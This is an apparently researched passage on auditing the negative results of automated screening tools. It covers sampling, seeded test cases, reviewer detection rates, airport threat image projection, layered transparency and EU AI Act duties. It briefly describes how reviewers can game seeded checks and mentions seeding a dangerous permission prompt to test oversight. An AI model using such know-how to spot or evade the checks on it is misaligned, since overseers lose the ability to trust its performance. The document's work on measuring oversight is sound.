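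Some software varies the chance of selection case by case instead of by group. Bron and colleagues describe AutoStop, which favours documents near the top of the ranking and then weights each sampled document to offset its higher or lower chance of selection. The result, called a Horvitz–Thompson estimate, is unbiased as long as every document had some chance of selection, so even documents with a score of zero must have some chance of being audited.

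Strata can also be based on something other than scores. The embolism tool returned only "positive" or "negative", so Ambrogio and colleagues could not have stratified by score, but they could have stratified by scanner or type of scan. Cases the tool failed to process need their own stratum, because a sample drawn only from negative results would miss them. The embolism tool rejected 61 scans, 34 of them for unknown reasons.

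### When to read everything again

An audit is of little use unless the organisation has decided in advance what result would change its plans. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), a checklist for language models that screen scientific literature, asks anyone deploying one to set and justify the acceptable share of missed evidence beforehand, and to have a rule for escalating problems. Without such a rule, it is tempting to explain away a bad result, especially late in a project. Berman notes that if a late test uncovered enough missed documents, a party could have to collect, review and hand over its documents again. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues therefore recommend testing early in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*. Three of the five authors work for Relativity, but following this advice costs the company's customers little.

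The rule for choosing cases can determine when to read the whole list. If catching an error is worth ten hours of work, reading a random negative is worthwhile when its chance of being wrong is just under 1% or more. The organisation could therefore decide to read the whole list if it finds at least three errors in a simple random sample of 300. If the auditor recognises every error, this would happen only 16% of the time with the example's five errors, when a full reading isn't worthwhile, and about 97% of the time with 20. Where a miss could kill someone, the organisation should instead act on the highest number of errors that the sample leaves possible. Even a sample with no errors may then be too small to justify leaving the rest unread.

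The nature of the errors can matter more than their number. Roitblat (2021) asks in *FOMO* whether the documents a legal search misses justify the effort of looking for them. One missed memo on a new subject might justify that effort, even though ten missed copies of an email that both sides already have would not.

A single error can also expose a fault that affects many cases. If the auditor finds a contract whose second page never loaded, the organisation should look for every contract with the same problem, whatever the estimated error rate. That may mean checking only thirty files, and it will probably turn up more errors per hour than reading them all. The other 970 negatives need reading only if a fresh random sample, drawn after the repair, still contains too many errors.

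## Testing whether reviewers still catch rare errors

If the reviewer reads all 1,000 negative results and reports only one error, the tool may have made very few errors, or she may have stopped paying attention after the first two hundred cases. Her report would look the same either way. The average number of errors she reports is the number in the list multiplied by her detection rate, the share of errors that she catches. A reviewer who catches 70% of five errors and one who catches 20% of seventeen will both report three or four on average.

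A longer record helps only slowly. If she reads 200 random negatives a week, they contain one error on average. She would have nothing to report in about half of the weeks if she caught 70% of errors, and in about four weeks out of five if she caught 20%. One week without a report is therefore very weak evidence of how well she detects errors.

The organisation can tell the two explanations apart by mixing seeded cases, whose answers it already knows, in with the real ones and counting how many the reviewer catches. Evans and colleagues slipped fifty confirmed cancers into a clinic's ordinary work, and Anthropic swapped a harmless permission prompt for a dangerous one. Psychologists call such cases probes or catch trials. They may also help the reviewer find real errors, because they make positive cases more common.

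### Four experiments with seeded cases

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether seeded cases improve the search for real targets. In the first, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. In one block they judged 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T, and got no feedback. In another they judged 250 displays of the same kind plus 50 extra ones with feedback. Half of the students saw the extra displays together in the middle of the block, and half of those displays contained a T. The other students saw the extra displays scattered through the block, and all of those displays contained a T. After each answer on an extra display, a message gave the result and a red circle marked any T.

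The students found more of the real Ts in the block with extra displays, and scattering the extra displays worked about as well as grouping them. The students also took slightly longer to decide that a display had no T, about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8. False alarms stayed below 2.2% throughout.

The second experiment tested whether the benefit extends to targets that do not resemble the seeded ones. 160 students looked for either a T among Ls or an O among Qs, and the researchers varied how many of the 50 seeded displays contained each letter. The more often a letter appeared in the seeded displays, the more its detection tended to improve. When all 50 contained the same letter, students found that letter more often but got no better at finding the other.

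In the third experiment, the researchers tracked the eye movements of 32 students. One letter appeared in 80% of the seeded displays and the other in 20%. Detection of real targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. Early in each search, the students' eyes went to items that resembled the frequently seeded letter, so there were fewer targets they never looked at. They did not inspect more items before answering "absent", and they were no more likely to recognise a target once they had looked at it.

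The last experiment gave no feedback to about half of its 81 students, so they could not tell seeded displays from real ones. With both groups combined, detection of the frequently seeded letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, and the benefit did not differ reliably between the groups. Becker and colleagues conclude that seeded cases work mainly by making targets seem more common. Students who received feedback were more accurate overall, but their accuracy was averaged over both blocks, so the difference may partly reflect who was in each group. The experiment was also too small to rule out a moderate contribution from feedback. The researchers still recommend giving feedback, because a person who misses a seeded target and never learns about it has no reason to expect more targets.

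For a sorting tool, the second experiment matters most. If every seeded scan shows a large, bright tumour, the reviewer may get better at finding tumours like those but not the faint ones the tool missed. Becker and colleagues point out that threats in luggage vary so much that seeding every kind often may be impractical. They leave open whether seeding several kinds of weapon would help people find weapons in general.

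### The price in false alarms

The students in these experiments almost never mistook an L for a T. Such false alarms were too rare for the researchers to calculate discriminability (d′) or the criterion (c), so the results provide little evidence about harder judgements, in which a reviewer who expects more positive cases may also wrongly flag more negative ones.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) compared seeded cases with double reading and found this problem. In one arrangement, two people read every image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, only one person read each image at first, and spent the time saved on seeded images that always contained a target, which raised prevalence from 4% to 44% without adding to anyone's workload. When the targets were fuzzy discs that resembled tumours, people with seeded images found more of them, but false alarms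 nearly tripled, to about 20%, and discriminability stayed roughly the same. Chen and Howe had hoped to take the method to a clinical trial but advised against one. With only seven pairs of first readers, their experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement.

They also describe an earlier luggage experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, who inserted ten bursts of 40 bags into a series of 1,000. Targets appeared in 2% of the 1,000 bags and in half of the bags in the bursts, and people received feedback only during the bursts. People no longer missed a larger share of targets among the 1,000 bags than in the bursts, but they raised more false alarms and d′ hardly changed. In two later studies of bursts, with airport screeners and with specialists who look for cervical cancer, d′ improved. A designer should therefore expect seeded cases to make reviewers more willing to flag a case, but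 should not count on an improvement in d′.

Whether seeding is worthwhile depends on the list. Becker and colleagues' first experiment had one seeded case for every five real ones. At that rate, the hundred highest-scoring negatives need 20 seeded cases, which take 40 minutes to read. If the reviewer's detection rate rises by 7.6 percentage points, as in the eye-tracking experiment, she will find about 0.3 more of the four errors. At ten hours per catch, that is worth about three hours. Subtracting the reading time leaves about 140 minutes, enough to follow up 14 extra false alarms. The seeded cases are therefore worthwhile unless her false-alarm rate rises by more than about 15 points, for instance from 20% to over 35%.

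On the full list of 1,000, the same ratio requires 200 seeded cases and nearly seven hours of reading to find about 0.4 more errors. That is too much time for so small a gain, even if seeding causes no extra false alarms. Adding a few seeded cases to a long list can still be worthwhile to measure the reviewer's detection, but they probably won't improve it much.

### When feedback makes people less strict

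Becker and colleagues recommend feedback on seeded cases, but Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every case makes people stricter about rare targets. The two are compatible because the feedback covers different cases. If reviewers got feedback on all 1,000 negatives, nearly all of it would be about true negatives. By contrast, feedback on a seeded positive case always shows the reviewer that there was something to find.

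Caruso and colleagues explain the bursts in the same way. People who get feedback only when targets are common use it to estimate how common targets are everywhere. An organisation that has just audited a sample should therefore be cautious about sending its reviewer hundreds of "correct" messages.

Seeded cases work by making errors seem more common than they are, but this does not require deceiving reviewers. Chen and Howe told their participants that they had added many images to raise the prevalence, because they did not think a clinic could deceive its radiologists. The participants still became less strict. An organisation can therefore tell reviewers that it uses seeded cases, and roughly how many, without identifying them in advance.

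### Lying to reviewers about their errors

An easier way to make a reviewer more willing to flag possible errors is to tell her that she is missing more than she really is. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* tested this on people without medical training, who looked for cancers in 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained one. After each block of images, some participants read that most people miss 20% of cancers but that they were missing about 40%. These participants all received the same figures, whatever their real performance.

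Participants who got this bad news missed fewer cancers than those who got no feedback, but they also raised more false alarms. The two groups' d′ did not differ reliably, so the bad news had mainly made participants more willing to report a cancer. Falsely telling people that they were doing better than average made no measurable difference. In a second experiment, the researchers gave people bad news about both misses and false alarms, hoping to reduce both. False alarms went up instead, and misses did not fall significantly.

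Kunar and colleagues also tried honest methods. Signing a pledge to search carefully reduced misses among people looking for letters, but not among people looking for cancers. In another experiment, some participants read a plain description of breast screening, while others read a more emotional one that stressed the harm from wrong diagnoses and said their effort could help save lives. The second group missed fewer cancers, with no measurable increase in false alarms. However, each group had only 20 people, which may have been too few to detect a small increase. Professionals who already know what is at stake also might not respond to such a text.

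False feedback is a bad idea at work even if it reduces misses. A reviewer who discovers the lie has good reason to distrust every later figure, including accurate ones about the tool. An invented miss rate could also affect a decision about her pay or her job. Kunar and colleagues chose believable figures and did not test whether people would accept more exaggerated ones, so nobody knows how long the effect would last if a reviewer were suspicious. An organisation that uses seeded cases does not need to lie, because it can tell her how many of them she actually missed.

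### Attempts to make people search more thoroughly

Many other remedies try to make people look longer or at more of the image. Most have failed:

- Forced delays. Making people wait before they answer can prevent hasty keypresses in simple searches, but it did not reduce misses in difficult ones.
- Split displays. Showing half of the items first and the other half afterwards did not reduce the effect of rarity.
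- Gaze feedback. Drew and Williams (2017), in *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*, used eye tracking to show people which areas they had already searched or missed. Across six experiments, they found essentially no benefit. One version did help, by showing people the unsearched areas after their first answer, but the benefit disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment almost exactly.
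- Filming. People who knew that a camera was recording them found more targets overall, but rarity affected them as much as before.

The failure of gaze feedback is surprising because people never look at many of the targets they miss. People may find it hard to use a map of their own eye movements while searching, or they may look at the remaining areas without expecting to find anything. The second explanation would fit the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, in which rarity mainly changed how much evidence people demanded.

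The evidence on double reading is mixed. Becker and colleagues and Chen and Howe cite 2007 work by Wolfe and colleagues as evidence that a second reader does not solve the problem, while Kunar and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that a second reader helps. A later experiment by Kunar and others found fewer misses with a second reader. The benefit depends on whether the two readers miss the same cases. If each misses 30% of cases, both will miss only 9% when their misses are independent, but the full 30% when they always miss the same ones.

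One change to the task did eliminate the low-prevalence effect. Researchers asked people to pick the item that looked most like a target, instead of asking whether a target was present. But this meant people picked an item on every display, including the vast majority that had no target. When other researchers added a second step, in which people decided whether the chosen item was a target, the effect came back.

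Paying people for correct answers and penalising misses has also reduced the effect. Like seeded cases, payment gives people a reason to be less strict rather than just more time to look. Paying a reviewer of negative results this way could be risky, though, because nobody knows about most of her misses. Without seeded cases, the organisation could only pay her for the errors she reports.

### Threat image projection

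Airports have used seeded cases for years. Weapons are so rare in passengers' bags that a security officer could miss every one for a long time without anyone noticing. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the X-rays of real bags. When the officer reports one, the software displays a message that it was fictional, and it records the share she finds. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that at many airports under EU rules, officers who find less than a minimum share must have more training and pass a test before they return to screening.

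At the European airport the researchers studied, officers found 88% of the projected threats. To check whether this figure was realistic, the researchers asked 51 officers to rate 600 of the images. The officers judged 34% of them unrealistic, including 65% of those with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag. In some of the unrealistic images, the software had put the item in an odd place or at an odd angle, such as a bomb that seemed to float above a laptop. Others showed something no attacker would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse.

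Unrealistic images are probably easier to spot, so the 88% detection rate is likely too high for real threats. But even if officers found every unrealistic image, they must have found about 82% of the others to reach 88% overall, so recognisable mistakes in the images raised the rate by about six percentage points at most. The larger uncertainty is whether the realistic images are as hard to spot as a real bomb that someone has tried to hide, and we can't tell that from the ratings.

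The scores are more useful for comparing officers. Riz à Porta and colleagues cite evidence that officers who find more projected threats also do better in a separate certification test. There is less public evidence that the system helps officers catch more real threats. Becker and colleagues mention a finding that detection improved at airports that had adopted the system compared with those that had not, but the two groups of airports may have differed in other ways. They also mention screeners who said the system made the work more engaging. US performance data are classified.

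### Measuring the reviewer's detection rate

The same method can test a reviewer who reads the hundred highest-scoring negatives in each batch. The best cases to seed are positives that the tool previously called negative, such as errors from past audits or cancers that doctors found later and could then see on the original scan. Someone has to confirm independently that each case is positive. The seeded cases should include every kind of error the organisation knows about, because a reviewer who catches one kind may miss another.

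The organisation should give seeded cases the same layout, dates and labels as real ones, place them at random, and show each one to a reviewer only once. It must also prevent anyone from acting on them, for instance by telling the reviewer about the test when she files her report, as Evans and colleagues did.

For measurement, the rate can be low. Five seeded cases per batch add ten minutes of reading and raise prevalence in the list from 4% to just under 9%. After five batches, the reviewer has read 25. If she finds 18, her estimated detection rate is 72%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 51% to 88%. She may be missing half of the errors or only one in eight. More cases narrow the range slowly:

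| Seeded cases found | Detection rate | 95% confidence interval | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 25 | 72% | 51% to 88% | 50 minutes |
| 36 of 50 | 72% | 58% to 84% | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 72 of 100 | 72% | 62% to 81% | 3 hours 20 minutes |

An organisation should not rank its reviewers on 25 cases each. A reviewer who finds 80% of errors in the long run would find 18 or fewer out of 25 about 22% of the time. Pooling the results of several reviewers gives a better estimate of how well the review works as a whole, though it can hide one reviewer's poor performance.

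The reviewer's detection rate also helps estimate how many real errors were in the cases she read. If she catches 72% of errors and finds three real ones, there were probably about four. The confidence interval for her detection rate, based on 25 seeded cases, gives a range of 3.4 to 5.9, but the true range is wider because three is itself a small number. The estimate works only if the real errors are as easy to find as the seeded ones.

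#### Deciding what counts as failure

Before it sees any results, the organisation should choose the minimum share of errors that the reviewer must catch. The rule for choosing cases gives one possible minimum. If a catch is worth ten hours and the false-alarm rate is 20%, reading the top hundred cases is worthwhile as long as she catches at least 16% of the errors. But an organisation that accepts 16% can hardly present the review as a serious check on the tool.

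A better minimum comes from what the organisation promises. Suppose it wants to find 95% of all positive cases, or 47.5 of the 50. If the reviewer recognises all 45 on the flagged list, she has to find 2.5 of the four errors among the top hundred negatives on average, a detection rate of 62.5%. With 25 seeded cases, the organisation could use these rules:

- If she finds 21 or more, the whole interval is above 62.5%, and the review continues as it is.
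- If she finds 10 or fewer, the whole interval is below 62.5%. The organisation stops relying on the review and redesigns it.
- If she finds 11 to 20, the result is unclear, and she reads more seeded cases.

Her result of 18 out of 25 is unclear. Even 72 out of 100 would fall just short of a pass, because its interval starts at 62.1%. As with repeated audit samples, the organisation also has to set a limit on extra rounds in advance.

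What to change depends on why she missed the cases. Nearly all of the real negatives are truly negative, so the organisation can estimate her false-alarm rate from the ones she wrongly flags. Together with the seeded cases, this gives her d′ and criterion:

| Seeded cases caught | False alarms | d′ | c | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 20% | 1.4 | 0.1 | None obvious |
| 40% | 5% | 1.4 | 0.9 | Too strict |
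| 40% | 20% | 0.6 | 0.5 | Trouble telling cases apart |

The second reviewer resembles Ben, the strict reviewer described earlier, so telling her to flag more cases or mixing flagged cases into her list might help. The third resembles Carla and is more likely to need shorter sessions, training or a clearer display. These figures are rough because there were only 25 seeded cases, so it also helps to check which ones each reviewer missed. If a reviewer caught every error of one kind and missed every error of another, the average would hide a problem that is easy to fix.

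#### Gaming and easy cases

People who know they are being measured may try to improve the score instead of the reviewing. A reviewer can raise her detection rate by flagging nearly everything, so the organisation should never judge that rate without also checking her false-alarm rate. She may also learn to recognise seeded cases by an old date, an unfamiliar scanner or a patient she has seen before. Riz à Porta and colleagues worry that airport officers will search for signs that an image has been artificially inserted instead of searching for weapons. Managers can cheat too, by choosing obvious cases that make the review look good. Someone outside the team should therefore choose the cases and replace them regularly.

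Even an honest collection of past misses is probably too easy, because it includes only errors that someone eventually found. Random audits give a less biased sample than complaints do, but an auditor can add only the errors she recognises. The rate is also measured while seeded cases are in the reviewer's list, and she may become stricter once they are gone. A high score is therefore weaker evidence than a low one. A reviewer who misses most of the errors that other people found is unlikely to be catching harder ones.

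## Keeping the full record open without putting it all on the screen

A reviewer who reads the flagged cases and the hundred highest-scoring negatives never opens the other 900 results. An auditor may sample some of them, but the organisation chose the cut-off, the audit and the seeded cases. Anyone who distrusts the organisation, or who has a different interest in the cases, may want all 1,100 results available for inspection.

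### The case for showing everything

A false negative often harms the person the case is about, and she has little chance to object. If a tool flags her scan by mistake, a radiologist looks at it and can correct the error, but nobody looks at a scan the tool clears by mistake. She may not even know that a tool was involved, though she may have evidence it lacked, such as a symptom that won't go away.

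The errors may also fall mostly on one group. Suppose a tenth of the cases in the running example come from a rural clinic with an old scanner:

| | Rural clinic | All other cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 110 | 990 | 1,100 |
| Truly positive | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Flagged | 2 | 98 | 100 |
| False negatives | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Recall | 20% | 98% | 90% |

A reviewer can't see this from the overall recall of 90%. She might notice that several errors came from the same clinic, but she can't judge whether that is unusual without knowing how many cases the clinic sent. Someone with the full record could count the results and see that the tool flags 2% of cases from the clinic and 10% of the rest. The clinic's patients might be healthier, so the count doesn't prove that the tool misses cases there. It is still a good reason to read the clinic's 108 negatives, which takes less than four hours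 and covers four of the five errors.

Whoever sets the filter decides what everyone else can find out. A vendor could choose a cut-off that hides embarrassing errors, and an honest manager could do the same without realising it. The plaintiffs who could not get LinkedIn's elusion estimates had this problem.

Finally, an expert may have a question the designer never thought of. Ackoff could not have exposed the faulty stock-control program if the company had thrown away its old daily reports.

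### Buried results and misplaced blame

Disclosing documents in bulk can also hide information. A company that wants to conceal a damaging memo can hand it over among a million other documents and truthfully claim to have disclosed it. A patients' group that receives 1,000 negative results needs about 33 hours to read them, as the reviewer does, and probably has less training.

Showing a reviewer everything can also make her responsible for errors she had no real chance of catching. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

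Suppose a manager gives the reviewer all 1,000 negatives to check in an eight-hour day. She has 29 seconds for each, about a quarter of the time she needs. If one of the patients turns out to have cancer, the log will record that the scan was on her screen and that she passed it. Even with enough time, a reviewer as good as the radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study would miss 30% of the errors. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, if an AI system causes harm and someone questions whether the organisation complied with the law, it will matter how closely the overseer followed her instructions. An instruction to "review all results" may therefore protect the employer more than the patient.

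It seems fair to hold a reviewer responsible only for cases that she had the time to read and the authority to change. The organisation should record which cases it asked her to read and how long it gave her. Someone more senior should approve the cut-off and take responsibility for the other 900 cases. A shortlist makes it easier to divide responsibility this way than a full display does, but if no one senior takes that role, nobody is responsible for the unread cases.

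Both objections are to showing one person every result, and neither justifies deleting the results or keeping them secret. Most of the reasons for making the results available also don't depend on what the reviewer sees. The patient needs her own result, the analyst needs counts by clinic, and the expert needs to be able to search the results.

### Storing, searching and displaying

A designer can therefore make separate decisions about what to store, what to make searchable and what to display by default. For the running example, they might look like this:

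| | Contents | Main users |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | All 1,100 results, with the original input, the score, the cut-off, the tool's version, whether a person saw the case and what she decided | Investigators, after something goes wrong |
| Searchable | The same results by clinic, scanner, date or score, and each patient's own result | Auditors, outside experts and patients |
| Displayed by default | The 100 flagged cases and the 100 highest-scoring negatives | The reviewer, every day |

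The stored record needs more than the final labels. If a missed cancer is discovered two years later, investigators have to find out whether the tool gave the scan a low score, gave it a fairly high score that still fell below the cut-off, or showed it to a reviewer who dismissed it. Each needs a different fix. Running the scan through the tool again may not show what happened, because the vendor may have updated the tool since.

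A record can be open without being searchable. Someone who receives the 1,100 results as a printed list, ordered by patient number, would have to sort them by hand to find the problem at the rural clinic.

The default display can also include a line at the top of the list stating that 900 results are not shown, with the result of the last audit and a link to the hidden results. The reviewer reads this line once a day instead of once a case, so it takes almost none of her time.

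Storing every scan or loan application is risky because a thief who breaks in could take them all. Access should therefore depend on who is using the records. A patient can see her own result and an approved researcher can search records without names, but neither needs access to everyone's medical history.

### Whether anyone opens the second layer

In BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021), members of the British public came up with a layered arrangement themselves. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a UK government body, wanted to know how public bodies should tell people about the algorithms they use. The researchers recruited 36 people, and 32 completed the study. Over four weeks, participants did online tasks and joined 90-minute video discussions. They considered three uses of algorithms: scoring video job interviews, predicting where police officers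 will be needed, and checking number plates in a car park.

Hardly any of the participants had known that public bodies used algorithms. Once they learned more, they wanted to see a great deal of information. As they thought about when they would come across it in daily life, they became more selective, but they still wanted all of it to be available somewhere. In the last phase, they helped to design notices with two tiers:

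- The first tier briefly describes what the algorithm does, why the organisation uses it, and where to ask questions or learn more. People receive it without asking, before or when they encounter the algorithm.
- The second tier holds everything else, including data sources, risks, human oversight and technical details. Anyone can look it up, for instance on a website.

Participants wanted more active notice when a mistake seemed more likely or more harmful. On average, they rated their trust in the algorithm at 3.9 out of 10 for job interviews, 4.7 for policing and 7.5 for parking. The transparency standard that the UK government published for public bodies later in 2021 also had two tiers.

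The study is good evidence that people can want full disclosure without wanting to read it. Participants expected to look at the second tier only if they had a problem, and they counted on journalists and researchers to check it for them. But when BritainThinks asked which kind of access mattered most, only 3 of 32 chose detailed information for experts, journalists and charities. Some participants later came to think expert access mattered more than their own.

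Participants also ranked technical details eighth out of nine kinds of information. This category included the algorithm's accuracy and failure rates, which an outsider would need to work out how many cases a tool misses. Some participants preferred not to hear about risks at all. A public body that designs its notices around what people ask for could easily leave the miss rate where few people will see it.

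The study is of limited use to designers because its participants were paid and, after several weeks on the subject, knew more about it than most people do. They also discussed descriptions of algorithms, not lists of individual results.

Luria (2022), in *This is Transparency to Me*, found a similar pattern among social media users. In a study for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, she asked 30 people to sort cards by how much they wanted to know about the algorithms that choose the posts they see. They cared more about why they saw certain posts than about what the platform filtered out, and had little interest in technical explanations. One said that companies often include such material "and I skip it". Luria recommends giving technical details separately to specialists, partly to reduce information overload.

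Sixteen of the participants returned to try four mock-up reports about an imaginary platform. They liked charts and being able to change settings, and tended to skip a written explanation to get to an interactive feature. One expected to play with that feature only once, so enthusiasm in an interview is weak evidence that people would keep using such a report.

The posts that a platform filters out resemble the thousand negative results, so the lack of interest in them suggests that the public may not find false negatives. But missing a friend's holiday photos does little harm, and people may care much more about what a tool filtered out if it could include their own tumour.

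#### A second layer with little in it

Even someone who opens the second layer may not find anything she can use. *Behind the Feed* (Guo and Wei, 2026) recorded 210 places where six social media apps gave users information about recommendations, advertising or moderation. Only 18% appeared on the same screen as the decision. Reaching the information took a median of two steps overall, four if it was in the settings and five if it was on a documentation page.

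Just 14% linked to a history, log or public archive that a user could check, and 5% offered a way to contest a decision. Most of the apps' second layer was therefore explanation that users could not verify. A designer who adds a page about how the tool works, but no record of its results and no way to appeal, has not answered the argument for showing everything.

#### How many people need to look

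None of these researchers measured how often people open a second layer in real use. Whether a low figure matters depends on how many people an error affects. Suppose each person with a wrong result has a 2% chance of looking it up, realising that it is wrong and objecting, and that they act independently:

| People with a wrong result | Chance that each one objects | Chance of at least one objection |
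|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 10% |
| 200 | 2% | 98% |
| 5 | 30% | 83% |

An open record can therefore expose a fault that affects hundreds of people even if almost nobody looks. It is much less useful for five isolated false negatives, unless the organisation tells people their results and makes it easy to object. Doing so might raise the chance from 2% to roughly the 30% in the last row.

People affected by a hiring decision may be able to catch errors themselves, since an applicant can see at once that the software misread her degree. This is less likely in medicine, where few patients can tell that a scan was wrongly read as clear. The organisation would still need audit samples and human reviewers to find those errors.

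An objection also achieves little if the recipient treats it as a one-off. The organisation should search the record for similar cases, as it would after an audit. Someone should also be assigned to open the second layer when nobody has complained, for instance to compare flag rates between clinics every month. The system can log how often people search the full record. If nobody has searched it for a year, the organisation shouldn't present it as a safeguard.

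### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many hiring and credit tools (listed in Annex III) and many medical devices (covered by the product laws listed in Annex I).

#### Logs

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. aai-institute's *record keeping* explains that the Act does not specify which data to record.

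The exception is remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare faces in a crowd with a watchlist. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires logs for these systems to record at least when people used the system, which database it searched, who verified the results, and the input data that led to a match. An operator can meet this minimum without keeping any of the faces that the system did not match, in which case nobody could check them for false negatives.

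There is a good reason for this gap, because keeping the face of everyone who walks past a camera would seriously intrude on people's privacy. That reason is weaker for hospital scans and loan applications, which organisations usually keep anyway.

#### Human oversight

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. Oversight measures must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. "As appropriate and proportionate", overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

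Article 14 does not require an organisation to show the overseer every output. But a list of flagged cases alone does not seem enough, because an overseer who sees nothing else cannot notice when the tool starts to miss more positive cases. Sending the overseer the results of regular audit samples seems to fit the article better than showing a thousand rows on a screen, though courts may interpret it differently.

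The article also requires that overseers can "remain aware" of automation bias. A provider might try to meet this requirement with a warning, but Kupfer and colleagues' recruitment experiment suggests that awareness may not be enough.

The rule for remote biometric identification is stricter. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can make exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. This protects people from false positives, but nobody has to check the faces that did not match.

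#### Explanations for the people affected

Article 86 gives some people a right to an explanation of a decision based on the output of an Annex III system. According to Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that made the decision must then explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

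This helps a rejected loan applicant contest her own result, but it doesn't show her other applicants' results, so she couldn't use it to find a pattern like the one at the rural clinic. It also usually doesn't help a patient whose scan a tool wrongly cleared, because most diagnostic tools are high-risk under Annex I, not Annex III.

#### Dates of application

In July 2026, the EU postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. Under the amended timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, Articles 12 and 14 apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. Article 86 was not postponed, so it applies from the general date of 2 August 2026. But the EU also postponed most of the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, so it is unclear whether a loan applicant can already demand an explanation under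 Article 86 or has to wait until December 2027.
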